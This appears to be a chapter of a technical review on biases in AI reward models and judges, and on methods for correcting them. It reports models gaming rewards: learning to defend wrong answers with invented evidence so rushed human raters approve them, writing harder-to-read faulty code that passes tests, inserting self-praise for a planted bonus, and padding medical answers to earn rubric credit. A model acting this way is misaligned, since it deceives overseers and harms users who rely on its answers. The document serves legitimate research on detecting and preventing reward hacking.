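The method did not work well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then preferred the wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Subtracting a direction for agreement with the user reduced this rate from 50 to 36 per cent for AllenAI-Llama-8B on the general knowledge test. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion fixed an error the model had made by itself, from 83 to 37 per cent. Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and the direction does not distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones. The preference for certain models' styles is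 also hard to subtract, because the features that make up a style vary with the prompt and overlap with content.

### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Biases are often correlated, so correcting one can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a length penalty:

reward = judge's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

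With λ = 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points. Raising λ from 0 to 8 cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on trivia questions that it answered in its own words fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the training had worked.

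The runs without a penalty stayed at the original model's level on confidence and trivia, which indicates that the penalty caused the damage, though it is less clear how. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the generator began to sound confident to earn the reward it could no longer earn through length. Shorter answers might also give a model less text in which to work out what it knows, which would lower accuracy without changing the judge's biases.

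Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or lowers quality, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In the proof, they keep the judge, the correction and the test answers the same and vary only the generator's starting point. Suppose one generator hedges equally often in short and long answers, while another hedges less in short ones. Rewarding brevity makes only the second generator hedge less, but the judge's test results are the same for both.

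A developer can check a correction to the judge by optimising a generator against the judge before and after the change, then comparing the resulting answers on true quality and every other suspected bias. Best-of-n sampling is enough for a basic check. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported the full check. Twelve showed that quality had improved after optimisation but did not track the other biases. Even the full check covers only the biases the developer lists, and it needs a trusted measure of quality.

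### Contrasting pairs

A developer can describe good answers and train the judge to ignore everything else, without listing biases. *RRM* (2024) does this by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. If only one of two answers responds to the prompt, *RRM* labels that answer the winner. A plain answer to the prompt therefore beats a long, well-formatted answer to a different one, so length and formatting predict the label less well.

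Crome, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs that differ in substance. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them while changing as little else as possible, and the better version gets the winning label. To teach the judge what to ignore, Crome puts pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer has any merit there, so a difference in score can only come from features such as length or tone. Ties have their own loss:

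tie loss = −½ × [log P(A beats B) + log P(B beats A)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Crome also discards new pairs that a conventionally trained reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base model, Crome scored 85.5 per cent on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, compared with 83.5 for RRM and 79.1 for a model trained the ordinary way. Among judges that compare two answers directly, Crome had a larger lead over RRM, 87.8 per cent to 82.5. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning questions. On the hardest chat questions, Crome's reward model scored 65.8 per cent, below the 69.2 for RRM's.

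Srivastava and colleagues also tested the judges on versions of the benchmark with edits that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases or added irrelevant text. The Crome judge that compared answers directly beat its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of edit. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8 per cent, in relative terms, from its level on the original benchmark, only slightly less than RRM's drop of 21.5 per cent.

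In best-of-n tests, GPT-4 compared the answers that Crome and RRM picked. With 4 candidates, Crome won 28 per cent of comparisons and lost 14 per cent. With 32, it won 45 per cent and lost 22 per cent. The rest were ties. Srivastava and colleagues take the growing win rate as a sign that Crome resists rare faults, which are more likely to turn up in a larger pool. But Crome won about twice as often as it lost at both sizes. Larger pools mainly made the two judges pick different answers more often, which reduced ties.

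Crome can remove a preference for style without removing a false belief, because a language model decides which version of an answer is more accurate. If that model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will replace Canberra with Sydney when improving an answer, and the judge will learn the mistake even though the pair is carefully controlled. The experiments could easily miss this. In the best-of-n tests, Gemma-2-9B-IT generated the answers, and Google developed both it and the model that wrote the pairs. Crome also did better than RRM on school mathematics, where the answers are known, but that is little evidence about false beliefs on other subjects.

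### Teaching the opposite bias

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, build training pairs around 12 named biases, including length, confident tone and citations. For biases of style, GPT-4o writes extra bad answers that contain subtle errors and display the feature in question. The reward model then learns to score the good answer above all the bad ones at once:

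loss = −log [exp(s₀/τ) / (exp(s₀/τ) + sum of exp(s/τ) over the bad answers)]

Here s₀ is the good answer's score, s is a bad answer's score, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences between them.

Zhou and colleagues measure bias by taking pairs that a judge ranks correctly, adding a biasing feature, and calculating the share of verdicts that become wrong. For a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, this share fell from 31.2 per cent with ordinary training to 9.3 per cent with their method. In a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the new training pairs mattered much more than the new loss. The share was 30.4 per cent with the new loss alone, 14.4 per cent with the new pairs and an ordinary loss, and 12.2 per cent with both.

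The Llama model's accuracy fell from 79.8 to 77.2 per cent on the original pairs and from 60.6 to 56.6 per cent on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements. On the pairs with added biases, it reached 83.7 per cent. That figure is suspicious, because a judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well with and without them. In the new training data the stylistic features appear in bad answers, so the judge may have learned that a citation or a confident tone is a sign of error. A judge that had learned this would score well on the tests for stylistic bias, since they also add the feature to the worse answer.

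Another possible explanation is that Zhou and colleagues kept only those altered pairs on which another language model still agreed with the human label, which may have made the pairs easier. Testing the judge on pairs where the better answer has the citation would help show which explanation is right. Adding such pairs to the training data would prevent the problem, because a citation would then no longer predict the label.

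### Searching for unknown faults

Adversarial training looks for faults that nobody has identified. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), an attack searches for answers that a reward model scores highly but that are probably bad. The method treats high uncertainty, estimated from two reward models, as the sign of a bad answer. Each such answer becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The chosen half is an ordinary answer that scored above average but below the attack's answer. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

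This method is poorly suited to shared errors. If both reward models overrate the same fault, they may show little uncertainty about it, so the attack misses it. An unusual but excellent answer could also cause uncertainty and be labeled as rejected. The attack's failure after two rounds shows only that this search could find no more faults.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside check instead. It trains a generator together with a critic, a second language model that reads each answer and names one thing likely to be wrong with it, such as a factual claim in a biography or a test case that a program might fail. A validator outside both models then checks that point. If the fault is real, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the generator 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. If the critic always found the weakest point, no other check would be needed, because the whole answer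 is correct when that point is correct.

RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent, using 77,000 checks. Training on checks of every claim reached 86.7 per cent but needed 439,000 checks. Training with the reward model ArmoRM reached only 72.3 per cent.

The critic and the generator started from the same base model, so the critic's separate origin cannot explain the improvement. Wu and colleagues tested the validator's role with Qwen3-4B by replacing its verdicts with random ones. They also tried a critic that stayed fixed while the generator trained:

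| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| RLAC with random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| RLAC with a fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Full RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The whole gain disappeared when the validator's verdicts were random, so the training depends on the information the validator provides. The validator can provide it even when the generator and critic are closely related. Training the critic mattered less than one might expect from the method's name, reinforcement learning with adversarial critic. The fixed critic produced an equally high share of correct facts, though partly because the generator learned to state fewer facts.

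Random verdicts add noise, but a validator that shared the generator's errors could do more harm. If both models treated Sydney as the capital of Australia, the validator would reward the critic for objecting to "Canberra" and penalise it for objecting to "Sydney". Even a good validator can check only the claims the critic objects to. If the critic accepts a false claim because it learned the same falsehood as the generator, the validator cannot check it. Wu and colleagues did not compare critics from different model families, a comparison that might show how often this happens.

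The biography experiments used FactScore both as the validator during training and to measure the final results. FactScore compares claims with Wikipedia, so it is independent of the generator's beliefs, but any mistakes it makes would count as improvement. The programming experiments used separate benchmarks for the final tests, and the gains were much smaller. The average score rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another.

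### A small budget of expert labels

No program or reference work can confirm a fault in a short story or a research plan, and expert time is scarce. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) therefore train a judge to imitate an expert. The generator trains against this judge for a while. The expert then assesses some of the generator's latest answers, the judge learns from these assessments, and the generator resumes training.

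In their experiments, the expert was a stronger language model. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. In both cases, the cheap judge started from the same model as the generator. Ye and Benton measured success as

gap recovered = (score with the method − score before training) / (score with direct expert rewards − score before training)

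The expert assigns all the scores. For stories, training directly on the expert's rewards raised the score by 39 points, so a method that recovers 80 per cent of the gap would raise it by about 31.

The untrained cheap judge recovered 8 per cent of the gap for stories and 39 per cent for research plans before overoptimisation began. Adding a rubric based on the expert's feedback to its prompt raised the figure for stories to 35 per cent but did not help with the plans. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's complete written assessments worked far better. For stories, 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 at each update recovered about 80 per cent of the gap, while 20,000 and 10,000 recovered all of it. For research plans, 3,000 and 1,500 recovered the whole gap, with about a tenth of the assessments that direct training needed.

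A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores did much worse. It had as much data as the best story judge, but the generator overoptimised against it within 200 steps of every update. When Ye and Benton used the written feedback without the scores, the result was as good as with both. Written feedback explains what was weak about a story, such as its plot or prose. A score of 60 does not include that reason, so a judge can reproduce the score by relying on some other feature that happens to be common in weak stories.

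The two judges differ in more than their training labels, though. The judge trained on full assessments writes out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other outputs a number directly, so some of the advantage may come from the reasoning rather than the labels. Testing a judge that reasons before scoring but learns only from numerical scores would separate the two explanations.

Ye and Benton found that choosing the hardest-to-judge answers for expert feedback was no better than choosing at random, whether they measured difficulty by how much the cheap judge's repeated scores varied or by how much it disagreed with the expert. They tested this only for feedback that went into the judge's prompt, which has room for 5 to 10 examples, so careful selection might still help with fine-tuning. The timing of the labels may matter more. Agreement between judge and expert declined during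 training, and overoptimisation was difficult to reverse once it had happened. In the experiments with prompts, Ye and Benton therefore had the expert score about 100 answers at regular intervals, to stop training before the damage became serious.

These results suggest that a judge built from the generator's own base model can still be useful if its labels come from another source. They do not show that people would be as satisfied with the stories or plans. If Opus overrates outputs with a certain fault, the judge could learn to do the same, the generator could then learn to produce that fault, and the measured success could be inflated.

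### Choosing with one judge and measuring with another

When a judge picks the answer it scores highest, that score tends to overstate the answer's quality, so the same judge is a poor source for measuring that quality. James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general problem in 2006 and called it the optimiser's curse.

In 2010, Hado van Hasselt introduced double Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that avoids systematically overestimating the value of actions. An ordinary Q-learning agent estimates the value of each possible action and uses the highest estimate to update its other estimates, so overestimates spread. Van Hasselt's agent keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience. It uses one set to choose the action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the first set overestimates an action by chance, there is no reason to expect the same error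 in the second. The method can, however, underestimate values.

With two judges, the remedy depends on how closely their errors are related. Suppose both judges' errors follow bell curves with equal variance, are unrelated to quality, and have correlation r. When the first judge overrates an answer by some amount, the second overrates it by r times that amount on average. So

second judge's expected overstatement = r × first judge's expected overstatement

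In the earlier example with 16 candidates, where quality and error each have a variance of 1, the winner's true quality averages 1.25. The two judges would report:

| Correlation between errors | First judge's score | Second judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.65 | 2.50 | 2.06 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

A second judge whose errors are independent of the first judge's gives the right answer on average, even if it is just as noisy. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.65, the second judge removes only about a third of the overstatement in the first judge's scores, and their agreement may falsely reassure a developer.

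A judge kept in reserve cannot help choose the best answer. If the two judges' errors are independent, choosing by their average score would raise the chosen answer's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.44, though the average score would still overstate that quality by 0.72. A developer who mainly wants the best answer should use both judges to choose, but one who needs to know how good the answers are should hold one back.

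The reserved judge also loses its value with repeated use. If a developer trains twenty versions of a generator and keeps the one this judge scores highest, the developer has used the judge for selection too, and only a third judge can give an unbiased estimate of that version's quality.

Human raters are useful as a second judge because they do not descend from any base model. But a reward model trained on their labels can learn which mistakes they overlook, and a generator trained against it can learn to make those mistakes. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found evidence of this in 2024 when they trained language models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, using rewards that imitated imperfect human evaluation. People with limited time then judged the answers. They approved more answers after the training, although the models had not become better at the tasks. The share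 of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed simple tests. The evaluators had not labelled the answers during training, but their errors were still related to the rewards because both reflected what people tend to miss when they are in a hurry. A new group of people is therefore not necessarily an independent judge. Wen and colleagues could measure the rise in false approvals only because they already knew the correct answers and had tests for the programs.

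## Criteria written by hand

A criterion written in advance is not trained from a base model, so it can avoid errors that a learned judge inherits. How well it does so depends on who writes it and what applies it. Some criteria are rules that a program executes, such as unit tests, which call a piece of code and check what it returns. Others are rubrics that a language model applies. A person or a language model can write either kind. A model's errors can affect a rule only if a model helped write it, but they can affect a rubric even if a person wrote it.

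Written criteria are much easier to read, dispute and repair than a reward model's learned preferences. Their faults also need not match the generator's. If a programmer forgets to test a function on an empty list, for example, that oversight is unrelated to anything the generator learned in pretraining. But such a fault can still do harm if the generator learns to exploit it.

### Rules that a program executes

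DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on reasoning tasks using rules executed by a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, in which the generator learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two checks, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. To check correctness, a program compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran code on prepared test cases. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

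R1-Zero did poorly on qualities that the rules did not check. Its text was hard to read, it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a rule that rewarded the share of words in the right language, though this slightly reduced performance. For general questions, it turned to reward models. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, labelled the 66,000 preference pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model, so this judge learned from a model closely related to the one it judged. DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

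Executed rules can also misjudge the answers they do check. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check the work of AI agents, includes correct solutions in an unusual form, which a rigid check might reject, and attacks that exploit a gap in the check, fake the signs of success or interfere with the checking itself. Gaps are common in programming tests. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline to generate harder tests for 26,600 programming problems. The share of passing programs that were actually correct was 11 percentage points higher than with existing tests. Generators trained with the harder tests also wrote better code.

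### Tests that a model writes

Developers often have a language model write the tests, sometimes the same model that wrote the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote programs for standard tasks, and the researchers kept those that ran but gave some wrong outputs. Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty programs. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

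A model's tests detected about 14 per cent of the faults when it wrote them after the code in the same conversation, and about 25 per cent when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find.

Both sets of tests ran nearly every line of code, so poor coverage does not explain the difference. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently, yet they detected more faults. This is probably because a model that has seen the faulty code puts the code's wrong output into the test as the expected result. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help.

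*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found tests of this kind for real software. One Java method was supposed to treat the text "abc" as equal to the same letters stored in a different type of object. The buggy version returned "false", and a model that had seen it wrote a test requiring "false". The study covered 11 models and 318 methods. The models wrote more tests that enforced the bug, and fewer that exposed it, when they were given the buggy code rather than the corrected code. The best remedy was to have the model describe what the code was meant to do, then write the tests from that description without seeing the code. Adding the description but leaving the code in the prompt did not help much.

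Hiding the code cannot prevent a model from making the same mistake twice. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied how models repair programs after a software library changes, and found that a model that misreads the library's release note tends to write tests that agree with its misreading. But it found no sign that models are especially blind to their own mistakes. It used every model's tests to check every model's repairs. On average, the tests accepted 16.1 per cent of wrong repairs written by the same model as the tests, and 18.7 per cent of those written by a different model. This is a good test of shared error because every model contributes to both averages, so differences in ability should largely cancel out.

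The test writer's ability seemed to matter more. GPT-5.6-luna wrote valid tests for 71 of the 73 tasks, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so for only 30. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) also found that models that were better at solving programming problems generally wrote better tests for them.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), by contrast, reports that tests built mainly from model-generated data missed far more bugs in code written by people than in code written by models. Such tests may concentrate on the mistakes that models typically make, which would be the opposite of a shared blind spot, or bugs in model-written code may be easier to find.

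Tests written by people have blind spots too. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,320 tests from four models and found that they concentrate on normal inputs and neglect unusual values and error handling, a bias already known from human-written tests. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model with access to relevant context wrote tests that caught 69 per cent of 29 real bugs, compared with 17 per cent for the projects' existing human-written tests. That comparison probably favours the model, because programmers tend to fix the bugs their tests catch before they are recorded.

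These studies suggest that a developer should have a capable model write the tests without showing it the code. Using a different model from the generator seems less important. People may still need to check the tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that plain-language specifications helped models write tests that caught more faults, but the tests were still unreliable.

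### How a rubric becomes a score

Most tasks have no answer key and no tests that a program can run, so developers turn to rubrics. A judge decides whether each item on the rubric holds, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = (weights of desired items that hold + weights of undesired items that do not) / sum of all weights

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate the patient should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose one answer gives just the safe dose and the reason for it, while another works through the formula in detail and recommends all 780 units:

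| Item | Weight | Short safe answer | Detailed dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 4 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation and the adjusted dose | 3 | No | Calculation only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says the condition is severe and needs caution | 2 | No | "Severe" only |
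| Gives the full dose without a warning (undesired) | 1 | No | Yes |

A strict judge gives the safe answer 10 points out of 23 and the dangerous one 8. A lenient judge that accepts the two half-met items gives the dangerous answer 13, so training would favour it. The weighted sum is a problem even with the strict judge, because the dangerous answer could match the safe one's score by adding a sentence about caution, without changing the dose.

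Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of a sum over the criteria. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this method improved results by up to 31 per cent, in relative terms, over training on ratings given without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from its errors. The comparison did not include a reward model. The method also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, which have known answers, by up to 7 per cent in relative terms.

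Another of their experiments compared sources of rubrics. The generator scored 34.8 per cent on HealthBench after training with physicians' rubrics, 35.9 per cent with rubrics written by a model that could see a reference answer, and 32.0 per cent with rubrics written by a model that could not. The physicians' rubrics therefore had no clear advantage over those from a model that could see a reference answer. Information from outside the model helped, as it did in RLAC.

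### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction, then graded answers on every question from 0 to 100. Where it could, it also wrote a program to check the question exactly. The researchers used the grades to choose preference pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They repeated the training with pairs chosen by two reward models, Skywork-27B and ArmoRM, and by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct without a checklist.

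| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| Arena-Hard (adjusted for style) | 42.8 | 48.4 | 44.4 | 50.3 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 37.1 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

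The checklist was the only method that improved every score, but the paper's title overstates these results. The checklist did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether answers obey the kind of explicit constraints that a checklist spells out. Skywork did best on the two benchmarks of general conversation.

The checklist's judge belonged to the generator's family, whereas Skywork-27B was built on Gemma and ArmoRM on Llama. A judge from the same family can therefore train the generator better than one from another family for some purposes, if it is given specific questions to answer. The judge's size does not explain this advantage, because the same judge did worse without the checklist. But the generator learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it had little chance to exploit the judge's mistakes. Grading 130,000 instructions also took about four days on eight high-end graphics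 processors.

The study also shows how developers can repair a written criterion. In early experiments, the generator sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly. Combining programs with a judge also helped catch errors. For one translation task, the model's program gave full marks to a jumble of several languages, while the judge gave the same text zero.

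### When the judge misapplies the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a rubric score can rise without the answers improving. Either the judge credits answers for rubric items they do not meet, or the rubric leaves out something important.

To measure the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between the scores had to come from the judge. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the items that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated

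exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end, according to the panel, most of what the generator was learning to earn credit for was missing from its answers. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. On HealthBench, the generator trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The generator trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

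The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the two made similar kinds of mistake. About 36 per cent of the false credits were for meeting only part of a requirement, as with the lenient judge in the bicarbonate example. Another 35 per cent were for something the answer implied but did not state, and 29 per cent for a point only loosely related. If all judges tend to make these mistakes, a panel would not remove them. But both judges come from OpenAI, so the similarity may not extend to other companies' models.

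Running three expensive models at every checkpoint is impractical for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no judge. The generator answers questions with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate

gap = average log probability of those answers without the rubric − average log probability with it

The gap is usually negative and approaches zero as the generator learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it measures only how well the generator has learned the rubric, so it can approach zero even when the rubric is incomplete.

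### When the rubric leaves something out

For the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the generator's answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained generator on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained generator's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

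The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Items about whether an answer contains a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format made up 90.2 per cent of the weight. Items about whether a claim is true, or whether the answer avoids something undesirable, made up only 8.6 per cent. Training raised the share of the first kind of item that answers satisfied from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for the second kind fell slightly. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

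Another model wrote these rubrics, but the rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench have the same imbalance to a lesser degree, with 76.1 per cent of the weight on presence. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. HealthBench may therefore miss much of the damage, which could explain why HealthBench scores rose in the strong-judge run even though the panel preferred the untrained generator.

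The panel's verdicts without a rubric are also the opinions of learned judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated this kind of comparison with two other judges. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained generator in 66 per cent of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94 per cent, which supports the earlier finding. But in science the figures were 1 and 90 per cent, so at least one of the two judges must be unreliable there, and only an anchor could show which.

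Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the judge's error known by adding it themselves:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has a chosen feature, otherwise 0)

The bonus rewarded a set of words, a blessing, a particular format or praise for the answer itself. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit it in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In one of these six runs, which rewarded self-praise on medical questions, the generator's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1. The same training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4.

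The generator began exploiting a rewarded feature sooner if its good answers already tended to contain it. In the instruction-following runs, answers that did the task well in early training were slightly more likely than others to contain the rewarded words, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 478. The researchers suspect that in the two runs with no exploitation, the generator produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus. This supports the earlier point that a judge's error does little harm while the generator almost never produces the answers that the error affects. The relationship is tentative because there were only eight runs.

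### Repairing the rubric

Three remedies appeared between August and October 2026. The simplest, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), leaves out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the rubric's items at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable. The generator is no longer sure to earn credit for one easy item, such as "well organised", at every step.

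The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, then graded them on other benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter generator trained on science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 50.4 without dropout and 57.4 with half the items left out. In medicine, dropout raised the score only from 28.2 to 30.1. The best scores during training were much closer, at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with it in science, and 31.2 and 31.5 in medicine, so stopping the runs without dropout early would have brought most of the benefit. Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. It cannot add a missing item, and a judge that misapplies an item still does so whenever that item is included.

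Near-duplicate items weaken the effect. If two items cover the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, both are left out only 25 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore also tried leaving out similar items together, which improved the results further.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead changes how the items are combined. It measures medical answers on coverage of each question's own rubric and on appropriateness, which depends on separate criteria written by physicians. Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained generator answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

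The method, called ProRubric, sorts items into two to five groups, and a group earns its weight only if every item in it holds:

group score = item 1 × item 2 × … × item m (each 1 if it holds, otherwise 0)

In the bicarbonate example, the formula, the safe dose and the reason for that dose might form one group worth 14 points. The dangerous answer would then get no points for using the formula correctly. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points.

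ProRubric raised coverage to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the existing items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which supports the claim that summing the items causes part of the problem. Making the answers 42 per cent shorter recovered almost none. Grouping can also lower the score of a safe but short answer. The one in the bicarbonate example does not state the formula, so it too would lose all 14 points of the group. The scores therefore depend heavily on which items are grouped together, and a language model decides that.

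Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that satisfies every item in the rubric but contains a serious defect, such as naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. If a separate quality check confirms the defect, a repair step revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one step and 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. The repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after reinforcement learning.

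One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, performed every role in writing and repairing these rubrics. The method therefore finds defects that this model can recognise but had not listed, and a falsehood the model had learned might become a requirement. Finding other defects would require a quality check by a person or against a reference work.

### Criteria that change as people read the outputs

Rubrics written entirely by people can depend on the generator too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The suggested task was to extract the names of things such as companies from 100 tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

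The researchers call this criteria drift and observed two forms of it. Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model produced. For example, two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

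Adding criteria makes a rubric better at catching the generator's actual faults, and people probably can't anticipate all of those faults without reading outputs. Loosening a criterion is riskier, because a fault that is common enough may come to seem acceptable. The generator's habits can then enter the standard even though no model wrote or applied it. But accepting "most" might instead be a sensible correction to a rule that was too strict, and it is not always clear which has happened. Reading answers from several unrelated generators might make the criteria less dependent on any one of them, but the study did not test this. The study was also small, with sessions of about an hour, and nobody trained a model on the resulting criteria.

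The study also illustrates the value of criteria that people can read. Two participants received the same program for checking hashtags, which looked for the "#" character. One wanted exactly that, while the other wanted the model to ignore any name in a hashtag. Participants who knew how to code could read such a program and see what was wrong with it. They found a model's verdicts harder to trust, partly because they could not edit them as easily.

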